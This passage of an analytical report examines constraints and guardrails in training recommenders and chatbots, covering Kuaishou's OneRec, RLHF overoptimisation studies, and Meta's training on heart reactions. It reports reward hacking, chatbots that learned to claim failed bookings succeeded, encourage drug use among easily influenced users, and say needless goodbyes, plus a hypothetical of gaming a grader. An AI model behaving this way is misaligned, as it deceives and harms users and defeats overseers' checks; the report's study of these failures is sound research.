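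The improvements grew slowly until day 80 and then sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the effect. The team attributes the gains to continued training but does not explain the sudden rise. A single long test cannot rule out another cause.

The method optimizes for retention and includes watch time and interactions as weighted terms in the reward. The live results cover only how often people used the app, so they do not show whether the new policy harmed anything else. Faster returns are also an ambiguous goal, because a user who opens the app every hour out of habit scores very well even if they would say in a survey that they regret the time.

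The same techniques could help a company keep retention above a minimum while it trains a model for another goal, but the delay would affect the multiplier as well as the policy. If each count of likes arrived ten rounds late in the earlier example with policies A and B, the multiplier would keep rising by 4 for ten rounds after the policy had switched to A, and would reach about 52 instead of 12. It would then need more than 40 rounds to fall back to 10. During those rounds, the company would use only A and lose watch time unnecessarily. A smaller step size would reduce the overshoot, but would also make the multiplier slower to respond to real harm.

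### Kuaishou's later systems

In 2025, Kuaishou began to replace its chain of ranking models with one model that generates recommendations directly. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version. The engineers first rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. At one setting, this training raised watch time but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.18% below the old system to 9.87% below it. When the model generated many more candidates per request, the training no longer had this effect.

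The engineers then replaced the single prediction with a learned preference score that combines viewing, likes, comments and other signals for each user. With this score as the reward, watch time rose by 0.21% on the main app and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.17%. The score is still a weighted term, though a more flexible one, because it sets no minimum for any of the signals.

The lack of floors shows in the live results. On its own, the new model matched the old system on time spent in the app (+0.01%), and the engineers describe it as equal in performance. But likes fell by 2.00%, follows by 2.88% and comments by 1.56%, so guardrails with a 1% margin on these signals would have blocked it. When the engineers used the reward model to choose among the new model's suggestions, all three rose by more than 2%.

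OneRec has one stated limit, a maximum share for videos from viral content farms, which mostly republish or clip other people's work. Without additional filtering, OneRec showed many more of these videos. When the model exceeds the maximum, the engineers multiply the reward for each such video by a factor between 0 and 1. Exposure to viral content fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

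This is close to a training constraint, because the penalty applies only while the model exceeds the limit, but the penalty's strength is fixed. Suppose a viral video has a reward of 0.9 and the best alternative has a reward of 0.4. A factor of 0.5 lowers the viral video's reward to 0.45, which is still higher than the alternative's, however long the model stays over the limit. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the alternative ranked first. The engineers report how much exposure fell but not whether it fell below the limit.

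The next version relies mainly on playing time. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played others of similar length. The top quarter of videos count as successes, those that users disliked count as failures, and training ignores the rest. In one test on the main app, watch time rose by 1.05% while comments fell by 4.98% and forwards by 2.16%. When the engineers added the new model's own recommendations to the training data, comments rose by 6.39% and forwards by 3.43%. The same reward can therefore lower or raise comments and forwards, depending on the training data.

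The engineers had observed reward hacking in the first version, and they argue that rewards based on real user behaviour avoid it. Such rewards avoid the errors of a reward model, but a recommender can still raise playing time in ways that don't benefit users or the platform. When the new model served all requests in a test group, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version. Nothing in the reward protected new videos, and the engineers found the problem only by measuring it in an A/B test.

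OneRec-V2 does not train on retention directly either. Its engineers rely on a rule that links playing time to long-term value, and they list this as a limitation. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026) at the Russian technology company VK make a similar criticism of the first version. They write that such training makes the recommender agree with its reward model and does not optimise long-term reward.

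Another Kuaishou team has continued to train on return visits, in the app's search engine. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a satisfaction reward that combines the time until the user's next search with whether the user returns the next day. The reward is zero if the user immediately rephrases the search, however soon they come back. This rule works like a strict guardrail on each search, because no gain elsewhere in the satisfaction score can outweigh a failed search. The system can apply the rule only because it can observe rephrasing for a single search, unlike a metric such as monthly retention.

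Zhou and colleagues also describe their task as constrained optimisation, but they set a minimum and a maximum for each ranking weight, which prevents any one objective from dominating the ranking. A minimum weight on likes does not guarantee a minimum number of likes, for the same reason that YouTube's fixed weights stopped working when the prediction model changed.

By 2026, watch time had become a guardrail in at least one Kuaishou project. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to broaden the range of videos people see, reasoning that users with more varied interests are more likely to return. They trained part of the recommender on users' responses to randomly chosen videos. In a live test on 10% of users, a seven-day retention metric rose by 0.029% and the number of interest categories per user by 0.097%.

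Kuaishou lists watch duration as a "constraint" in its results. It changed by +0.075%, with a 95% interval from −0.06% to +0.20%, so it would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1%. But the training algorithm set no lower limit on watch duration. Kuaishou checked it on the finished model, as in a launch gate.

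## Laboratory tests of constraints on language models

A language model writes new replies instead of choosing among existing videos, so training can lead it to produce kinds of text that its reward model has never scored. Researchers have tested whether constraints still work under these conditions, mostly with small models and with other models in place of human judges.

### Overoptimisation

Training a chatbot against a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tends to improve its replies at first. Beyond some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples replies that are too wordy and replies with invented information that creates an impression of expertise.

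Finding the turning point is expensive because people would have to grade replies throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaces these people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. This model supplies the labels for training a second reward model, the proxy, and the chatbot is trained to score well on the proxy. Researchers can then score any reply with both models and see when the two scores diverge.

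One reason the proxy and gold models come to disagree is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected replies that a chatbot wrote during training and paired them with replies from the original model. They checked how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same reply in a pair. The two agreed 76% of the time for familiar replies, but only 58% of the time for replies containing at least one word or part of a word that did not fit the proxy's training data. Guessing would give 50%. Unfamiliar replies also became more common as training went on.

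A company that collects ratings continuously can retrain its reward model on the chatbot's latest replies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times with a small chatbot. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, especially when the reward model was trained on the labels from every round. But the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup tested.

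Retraining also cannot fix errors in the ratings. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose replies that only appear to be what they want, and that their experiments do not capture this. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that accepts a wrong date.

### Constraining each score at its turning point

Moskovitz and colleagues found the turning point of each score and used it as a constraint. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line matched what the person in the transcript had said, allowing for synonyms. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of the wording's quality and variety in place of human grades.

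Researchers first trained models on each of two scores separately and noted the score at which quality began to fall. Because the two scores are correlated, the researchers also estimated quality for each combination of scores. The best combination differed from the two points found separately, and it worked better as a constraint.

They then tried several forms of constrained training, including these three:

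- Bring each score exactly to its turning point, while changing the original model as little as possible.
- Bring each score at least to its turning point, again with as little change as possible.
- Raise a weighted sum of the scores, but keep each one at or below its turning point.

The exact version needs a Lagrange multiplier that can become negative, which a floor on likes does not. A score above its turning point is a bad sign, so the multiplier goes below zero and training pushes the score back down.

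The first two versions produced better text than a fixed weighted sum, with the exact version slightly ahead at the end. The third was unstable and did less well. This comparison is fairer to fixed weights than YouTube's, because the researchers used ten training runs to choose the weights and ten to find the turning points. The exact version was also more stable when they trained for three times as long as the settings were meant for.

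The limits have to be accurate, though, because setting them 10% too low or too high led to worse text. Finding them also requires some access to the true measure of quality, which for a chatbot company would mean pausing training while people grade replies.

Dai and colleagues later ran the method as a baseline on a much larger chatbot, with 7 billion parameters, and used a gold model to judge the results. The constraint kept the proxy score near its limit, but the gold score continued to change. Very different replies can get the same proxy score, so limiting that score doesn't determine which of them the chatbot will write. The multiplier also made training unstable.

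Dai and colleagues compared the method with their own, which discourages words that do not fit the reward model's training data and which reached the highest gold score. They also used a single reward model, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues designed the method for several. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a steady score means steady quality.

### Limits on average harm

Moskovitz and colleagues constrained the same scores that training was meant to raise. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is closer to a product guardrail, because it limits a separate quantity. People compare pairs of replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model, R, and the second trains a cost model, C, which is meant to give harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The training problem is:

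maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ 0

A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on C. The researchers ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round, people also wrote prompts intended to provoke harmful replies. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper that used the same approach on a 7-billion-parameter model, reported lower harm and higher helpfulness, both measured with learned models.

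These papers showed that the approach could work on a chatbot, and later researchers have tried to make it more dependable. A multiplier may keep a limit only on average over training, as in the earlier example with policies A and B. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that companies deploy the last version. They show that in a simplified problem, the standard updates circle the solution and move further away from it. In the simplest case, with a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, which makes it about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. Their method predicts the next change in the policy and the multiplier and uses that prediction to correct each update. They prove that the last version then reaches the best permitted policy in an idealised setting, and gets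 close to it when the policy is a neural network.

Another approach removes the cost model. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, build on direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They train one chatbot for helpfulness, then use it to provide information about helpfulness while training a second on the harm comparisons. They report a good balance between helpfulness and harm on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, mistakes in the comparisons still affect the chatbot, now directly instead of through a cost model.

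A company can also apply the limit without retraining. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have an unchanged chatbot write several replies and pick the one with the highest R − λC. They choose the multiplier λ on a small set of prompts so that the average cost meets the limit. This method performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the chatbot. The limit may not hold if users send other kinds of prompts.

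### A constraint that held on its own score

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, report one of the clearest cases of a constraint working as intended. They used about 74,000 prompts for training and 7,000 for testing, each with two stored answers and human judgments of which was safer and which was more helpful. They optimized for safety while requiring helpfulness to stay above a floor, which they set 70% of the way from the starting policy's helpfulness score to the highest score the stored answers allowed.

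| | Before training | After training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score (target) | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness score (floor of −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Shortfall from the floor | 0.239 | 0.001 | 0 |

Training almost eliminated the shortfall, and the policy met the floor on new prompts. Helpfulness rose, and so did the safety score, which was the target.

But both scores came from models fitted to the human judgments, and nobody graded the answers the policy chose. If the helpfulness model overrates long answers, the policy would choose more of them and the measured shortfall would disappear, on new prompts as well as old ones, because the same model scores both. Latham and Moharrami say that their figures do not measure true welfare. The policy also only chose between two stored answers, which gave it far less room to exploit the models' errors than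 a chatbot that writes its own text would have.

They also identify a difficulty with setting any floor on a learned score. Comparisons show only which of two answers to a prompt is better and by how much. If the model scored every answer to a prompt 5 points higher, it would predict the same comparisons, but the average score would rise. A floor of −0.647 therefore has no meaning outside this model. Limiting how far helpfulness can fall from its current level avoids the problem, because the added points cancel out. Guardrails in A/B tests already take this form.

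To allow for errors in the helpfulness model, a company could raise the floor by the largest error it expects. Latham and Moharrami prove that a version of their algorithm with this margin meets the true floor with high probability. The proof assumes that true helpfulness is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, so it does not automatically cover reward models that learn their own features, as chatbot reward models usually do.

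### Gaming the constraint's score

Using the correction rate as a training constraint, rather than only as a launch gate, creates a direct incentive to exploit errors in how the company measures it. The constraint's multiplier rises until the measured shortfall disappears, and training will favour whatever change achieves this while reducing the target least.

Suppose a grader model counts a reply as a correction if it states the right date anywhere. The chatbot actually corrects 70% of users' mistakes and must reach a measured rate of 78%. Making more real corrections would reduce its thumbs-up ratings, but it would lose very few by agreeing with the user and mentioning the right date in passing. The measured rate could therefore reach 78% with no increase in real corrections.

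The company would need to check the grader periodically, and some natural checks can mislead. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks in which an answer must meet two conditions, such as being correct and being in the required format. A scorer judges only the format. A team might check the scorer by measuring how often it ranks a successful answer above a failed one among the model's latest answers, counting ties as half.

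This check becomes less informative as the model improves. Once the model has learned the format, almost all of its failures are wrong answers in the right format. Even a perfect format scorer cannot tell these from successes. If q is the share of failures that have the right format, a perfect scorer gets:

result of the check = 1 − q/2

On school maths problems, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, so a perfect scorer would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance. The actual scorer fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but still ranked successes above badly formatted answers 99.5% of the time.

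A team that believed the scorer had deteriorated might retrain it on the latest answers. Those answers contain few formatting errors, so the scorer can lose its ability to recognise such errors. In a separate experiment, retraining on overall success damaged the scorer and led to more broken constraints in every comparison. Keeping old failures in the data prevented this. A chatbot company could likewise keep a collection of uncorrected mistakes, including some from older models, and test its grader on them.

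### Testing the finished model on separate data

A model can also meet a limit on its training data partly by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with the Seldonian framework, a class of algorithms that must keep the probability of returning an unacceptable model below a chosen level, such as 5%. Their algorithm has four steps:

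1. It divides the prompts into two parts.
2. It trains the chatbot on the first part to be as helpful as possible, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost within the limit.
3. The chatbot answers the prompts in the second part, a cost model scores the replies, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company can keep its existing model.

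The test works like Spotify's non-inferiority test, except that a lower value is better. Suppose the limit is 0, the confidence level is 95%, and the costs of 1,000 replies have a standard deviation of 2. To pass, a chatbot must then have an average measured cost of about −0.10 or lower. A chatbot with a true average cost of −0.02 meets the limit but would pass only about 9% of the time, while one with a true average of −0.2 would pass about 94% of the time. Training with the pessimistic estimate makes it more likely that the chatbot's true average will be far enough below the limit to pass reliably. It also allows for the repeated use of the same prompts in training, which makes the model look better on them than it would on new ones.

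The algorithm combines a training constraint with a launch gate. The constraint makes it less likely that the company has no new model to release, and the gate rejects models that met the limit only on the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that it produced safe models with high probability.

The guarantee covers a single attempt. A company that gets "No Solution Found" will probably train again, and each new attempt raises the overall chance that an unacceptable model passes. The guarantee also applies only to prompts like those in the data.

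The most serious weakness is that the same cost model scores the replies in both parts, so a reply that exploits the cost model's errors in training will also pass the test. A company could avoid this by having people grade the second part. Grading 1,000 conversations for every release is manageable, and a measured correction rate of about 80% would be enough to show that the true rate is above 78%.

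### Models trained on simulated users

User ratings add a further difficulty, because the person who rates a reply is also the person it may influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with language models that played the part of users. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already had safety training, in four situations:

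- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gives better ratings to replies that encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool fails. The user cannot see this and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate later replies more highly.
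- In political conversations, the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user rewards agreement.

In each round, training made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated less likely. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. The researchers found the same pattern in another model family, Gemma 2, including its 27-billion-parameter version.

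Not everyone would probably reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a small share of "gameable" ones, who could be led to rate harmful replies well. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result also held without such hints.

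Standard tests would have missed much of this. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often stayed the same even when all users were gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

The experiments show what training can produce, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real product. The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, used conversations of only one or two exchanges, and describe the advice setup as unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators. That study involved lower stakes and paid evaluators, and a model usually has much less information about paid evaluators than about its users.

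### Filtering the training data with a judge model

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, review each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. Such a filter is in one way stricter than a limit on an average, because good conversations cannot make up for a bad one. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with conversations scoring above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid.

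The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This tactic avoided giving users bad news, and the judge model was less able to recognise it than an outright lie.

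Filtering failed in a different way on the therapy and political conversations. The judge detected and removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. The same judge could identify harmful replies from the finished chatbot, so a company that filtered its training data should still run the judge as a launch gate, on conversations like those in training.

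The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Harm to a minority under an average limit

None of these experiments combined an average constraint with gameable users, but such a constraint could fail. Suppose the chatbot corrects 80% of mistakes for 98% of its users and none for the 2% who are gameable. If all users make mistakes equally often, the overall rate is 78.4% (0.98 × 80%), which is above the floor of 78%. The constraint would therefore allow the chatbot to flatter every gameable user all the time. Collecting more data would not reveal the problem, and with about 30,000 graded conversations the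 chatbot would also pass a non-inferiority test.

A limit on average cost can hide even more harm, because harmless replies have negative scores that offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If 98 replies score −1 and two score +40, the average is −0.18, and the chatbot meets a limit of 0. A company could prevent this by counting every negative score as zero, which would raise the average to 0.8. It could then set a limit close to zero, which would still permit a few mildly harmful replies.

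An alternative is to limit the cost of every reply. Wei and colleagues explain that training a chatbot this way is hard, because every reply it might write would have to meet the limit. Most researchers therefore limit the average cost instead. Latham and Moharrami likewise state that their guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or replies.

Separate floors for different groups would protect only users whom the company knows to be at risk, and a model may learn during training to recognize a vulnerable group from details the company never thought to measure.

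Looking for the worst conversations may work better than measuring more averages. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, since general tests may lack the details that trigger the harmful behaviour. A company could also send the chatbot the same message with different user descriptions, as they did, and check whether replies become more flattering or less cautious when the user seems easier to influence.

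## Meta AI's training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues trained the chatbot to earn more hearts, with two other scores meant to keep it helpful and safe. In an A/B test, hearts rose by up to 28%, but the chatbot also began to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

### Why Meta chose hearts

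The team wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last criterion, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

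Odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 20% of users normally stay, the odds are 0.25. An 8% increase raises them to 0.27, so 21.3% stay.

This correlation does not show that more hearts make people stay. Someone who comes to the chatbot for company may both give more hearts and return more often than someone who wants a recipe. Han and colleagues controlled for factors such as how many messages and image requests users sent on the first day, but those measure how much people used the chatbot, not why. The A/B test raised hearts for randomly chosen users, so it could have provided better evidence, but its published results do not cover retention.

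Even if hearts did cause retention at this rate, a 28% increase in hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the increase adds less than 0.03 percentage points, and each 10 points would raise the odds by 8%.

### Predicting hearts

Because hearts are so rare, the team built a training set of one million examples in which 10% of the replies had one. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The team used this set to train a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

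The team then tested the reward model on ten past versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared these averages with changes in the rate of heart reactions from live users. The correlation was 0.95, and even with only ten versions, the true correlation is probably above 0.8. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block the launch of versions that would earn fewer hearts, together with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that slow signals such as retention can be much harder to predict.

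Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation did not show what would happen once a chatbot learned to exploit the reward model. The predictions remained fairly good. The average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the paper's confidence intervals. Because users did give more hearts, checking the reward model against live hearts could not have revealed the goodbyes.

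### The training set-up

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made the best-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

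Each reward model had its own prompts. The safety model scored replies to adversarial requests, the helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, and the heart model scored replies to messages from real users. The helpfulness model therefore did not penalize a needless goodbye in reply to a heart prompt. Helpfulness training could discourage such goodbyes only indirectly, through what the chatbot learned on other prompts. An ordinary weighted term would protect against them better because it would apply both scores to the same reply.

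The training used a variant of Mixture of Judges, a framework built for stricter limits. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) also recommend separate prompts for each task, because a single blend of scores may suit harmless questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. But they add judges that check each reply against fixed requirements. For example, one judge runs code against tests, and another is a language model that looks for needless refusals. One version of the method gives a reward of zero to any reply that fails a requirement. The version Meta used for hearts discards failing replies before picking the best one.

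The judges made a large difference on programming tasks. Standard training against a single reward model cut the success rate on one set of short problems from 51% to 0.2%, while three versions with judges scored between 51% and 63%. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from the strongest version, its coding scores also dropped sharply after 180 training steps.

Han and colleagues call their set-up linear mixing and describe no judges in it. They kept the framework's separate tasks but had no rule against premature goodbyes.

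### Results of the A/B test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. In the table, the heart-reaction rates and the share of messages containing "bye" come from the versions' replies to users, while the middle rows come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
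| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. Because a reward score has no fixed zero point, the differences in score are more informative than these percentages. Under the standard formula for reward models trained on comparisons, if one reply scores d points above another, the probability that an annotator prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If the average gap applied to every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's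 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's 56%.

Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. The team tried filtering such examples out of the heart data, which helped only slightly, and then relied on the safety score to compensate. Han and colleagues say the training largely maintained safety and helpfulness, but by these estimates, a launch gate that allowed violations to rise by at most one point would have blocked both versions.

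### Why saying goodbye earned hearts

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, and the last message is often a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but it could not account for the possibility that a heart was for earlier help. Training then taught the chatbot to produce farewells, which is much easier than improving the conversation before them.

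In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version because they did not see this repetition in the moderate one. But the moderate version showed more than half of the aggressive version's increase in "bye", and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

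The word itself probably explains little of the gain in hearts. If the additional farewells earned hearts at twice the average rate, as the older ones had, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase the heart rate by only about 2%, but Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because Meta measured hearts per message. For example, if 100 conversations of ten replies each produce one heart in total, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight replies and the total is still one heart, the rate rises by 25% to 0.125%. Meta could check this by reporting hearts per user and messages per user separately, as Microsoft recommends for the two parts of any ratio.

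### How certain the smaller gain is

The moderate version's 9.7% gain has a p-value of 0.034. At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts, so the gain is roughly 97 more. Han and colleagues calculated the p-value as if every prompt were independent. But Meta randomised users, and some users probably give hearts far more readily than others, so ten messages from one person provide less information than ten from ten people.

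Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a correction for the simplest case, in which all users send the same number of messages:

true variance = variance assuming independence × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of messages per user, and ρ measures how strongly reactions from the same user are correlated. The heart study reports neither. The moderate version's test statistic is 2.12, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The result would lose significance if the true variance were 17% higher, and with ten messages per user, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough to cause that. The aggressive version's statistic is 5.9, so its variance would have to be about nine times as large for the result to lose significance.

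The error can be much bigger than 17%. Deng and colleagues simulated page views from light, medium and heavy users, and found a true standard error of 0.0090 where the simple calculation gave 0.0052. An error of that size would raise the p-value to about 0.22 for the moderate version's 9.7% gain and to about 0.0006 for the aggressive version's 28% gain. The smaller gain may therefore be chance, but the larger one is very unlikely to be. Meta could get the correct figures from the same data by adding up each user's hearts and messages and measuring how much these totals vary between users.

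Correct p-values would not show whether the gains last. Sigerson and colleagues consulted platform specialists, most of whom agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days of a test, although they disagreed about how often this would change a decision. Users may give a newly affectionate chatbot more hearts at first and fewer once they get used to it.

### Rewarding hearts only for helpful replies

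Han and colleagues suggest a remedy that they leave to future work, which is to train for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. One way to write such a rule is:

reward = heart score if helpfulness ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the threshold t is 1 and a user says hello. An offer of help scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.02 for hearts, while a farewell scores 0.4 and 0.05. The farewell has the higher heart score, but it gets no reward under the rule because its helpfulness score is below the threshold. If the user has just said "thanks, that's all", the farewell might score 1.6 for helpfulness and keep its reward. Mixture of Judges was designed to enforce this kind of condition.

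Experiments on mathematics suggest that such a rule can work better than changing the weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying within a length limit. The length limit was much easier to learn, and cutting its weight by a quarter or a half made little difference. Short answers were then rewarded only if they were also correct. With the paper's own training algorithm, this raised accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Accuracy on an easier set of problems did not change.

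The comparison with hearts is imperfect because a mathematical answer can be checked against an answer key. Similarly, *ReCode* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning only if its program passes tests, since the model could otherwise raise its reasoning score without writing better code. Meta's condition, however, would depend on the helpfulness reward model, which can make mistakes. A chatbot might answer well enough to pass the threshold and then add a goodbye to get a heart.

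The threshold would also be difficult to choose. Xu and colleagues note that reward scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so a threshold of 1 could be easy to reach for a greeting and nearly impossible for a hard coding question. They therefore compare each reply with a reference reply to the same prompt. Meta could do the same and reward hearts only if the new reply is at least as helpful as the baseline's. This would be a guardrail with a margin of zero, applied to each reply instead of an average.

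### Choosing a counter-metric for goodbyes

Chatbots can often raise their scores by writing longer replies, a familiar kind of reward hacking, so Han and colleagues checked that the heart score was only weakly correlated with length. The aggressive version's replies were 2% shorter than the baseline's, and the moderate version's were 1% longer. Both versions would have passed a guardrail on length, because a chatbot can add a goodbye without writing more overall.

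The fall in the helpfulness score signalled a problem but did not identify it. Counting uses of the word "bye" would have identified it, but few people would think to track that word in advance, and a chatbot penalised for using it could switch to "take care".

The share of replies with a follow-up question would have been a better counter-metric. It fell by about half even in the version where the team saw no reward hacking.

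The team could probably have identified this counter-metric before training, because their data showed that people use hearts to close conversations. They could have listed what distinguishes messages with hearts from other messages and asked which of those features a chatbot could copy without being more helpful. Farewells would have been on that list, along with praise and exclamation marks. The team would have had more trouble predicting that the chatbot would answer a greeting with a goodbye, but they could have set a guardrail on follow-up questions without predicting that.

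Such a check would also need only about 1,300 replies from each version to detect a rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.0%, according to the sample-size rule used for A/B tests. Developers could generate that many from stored prompts several times during training, whereas Meta needed a million live prompts per version to measure hearts.

Follow-up questions would be less suitable as a training constraint. If the chatbot had to ask a minimum number of them, it could meet the requirement by ending every reply with "Anything else?" without giving people a reason to continue. A judge model could instead read each conversation and reject replies that would end it before the user is ready.

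That judge would also need a counter-metric, since it might reject farewells that users want. Xu and colleagues tracked needless refusals for a similar reason. Their version with the lowest safety violation rate, 1%, refused 24% of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke refusals. Another version had a 5% violation rate but refused only 4% of those requests.

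## Meta's character chatbots and a ceiling on reward scores

Engagement was the stated goal for Meta's character chatbots, whereas hearts were only one of several scores in Meta AI's training. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create these characters, give them a personality and chat with them for company or entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind them, which Meta built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

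For each version of the chatbot, annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The team trained the chatbot to score well on the reward model, tested it on live users, and used those users' conversations to train the next version.

### Breadth and depth of engagement

Meta had two target metrics. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engage at all.

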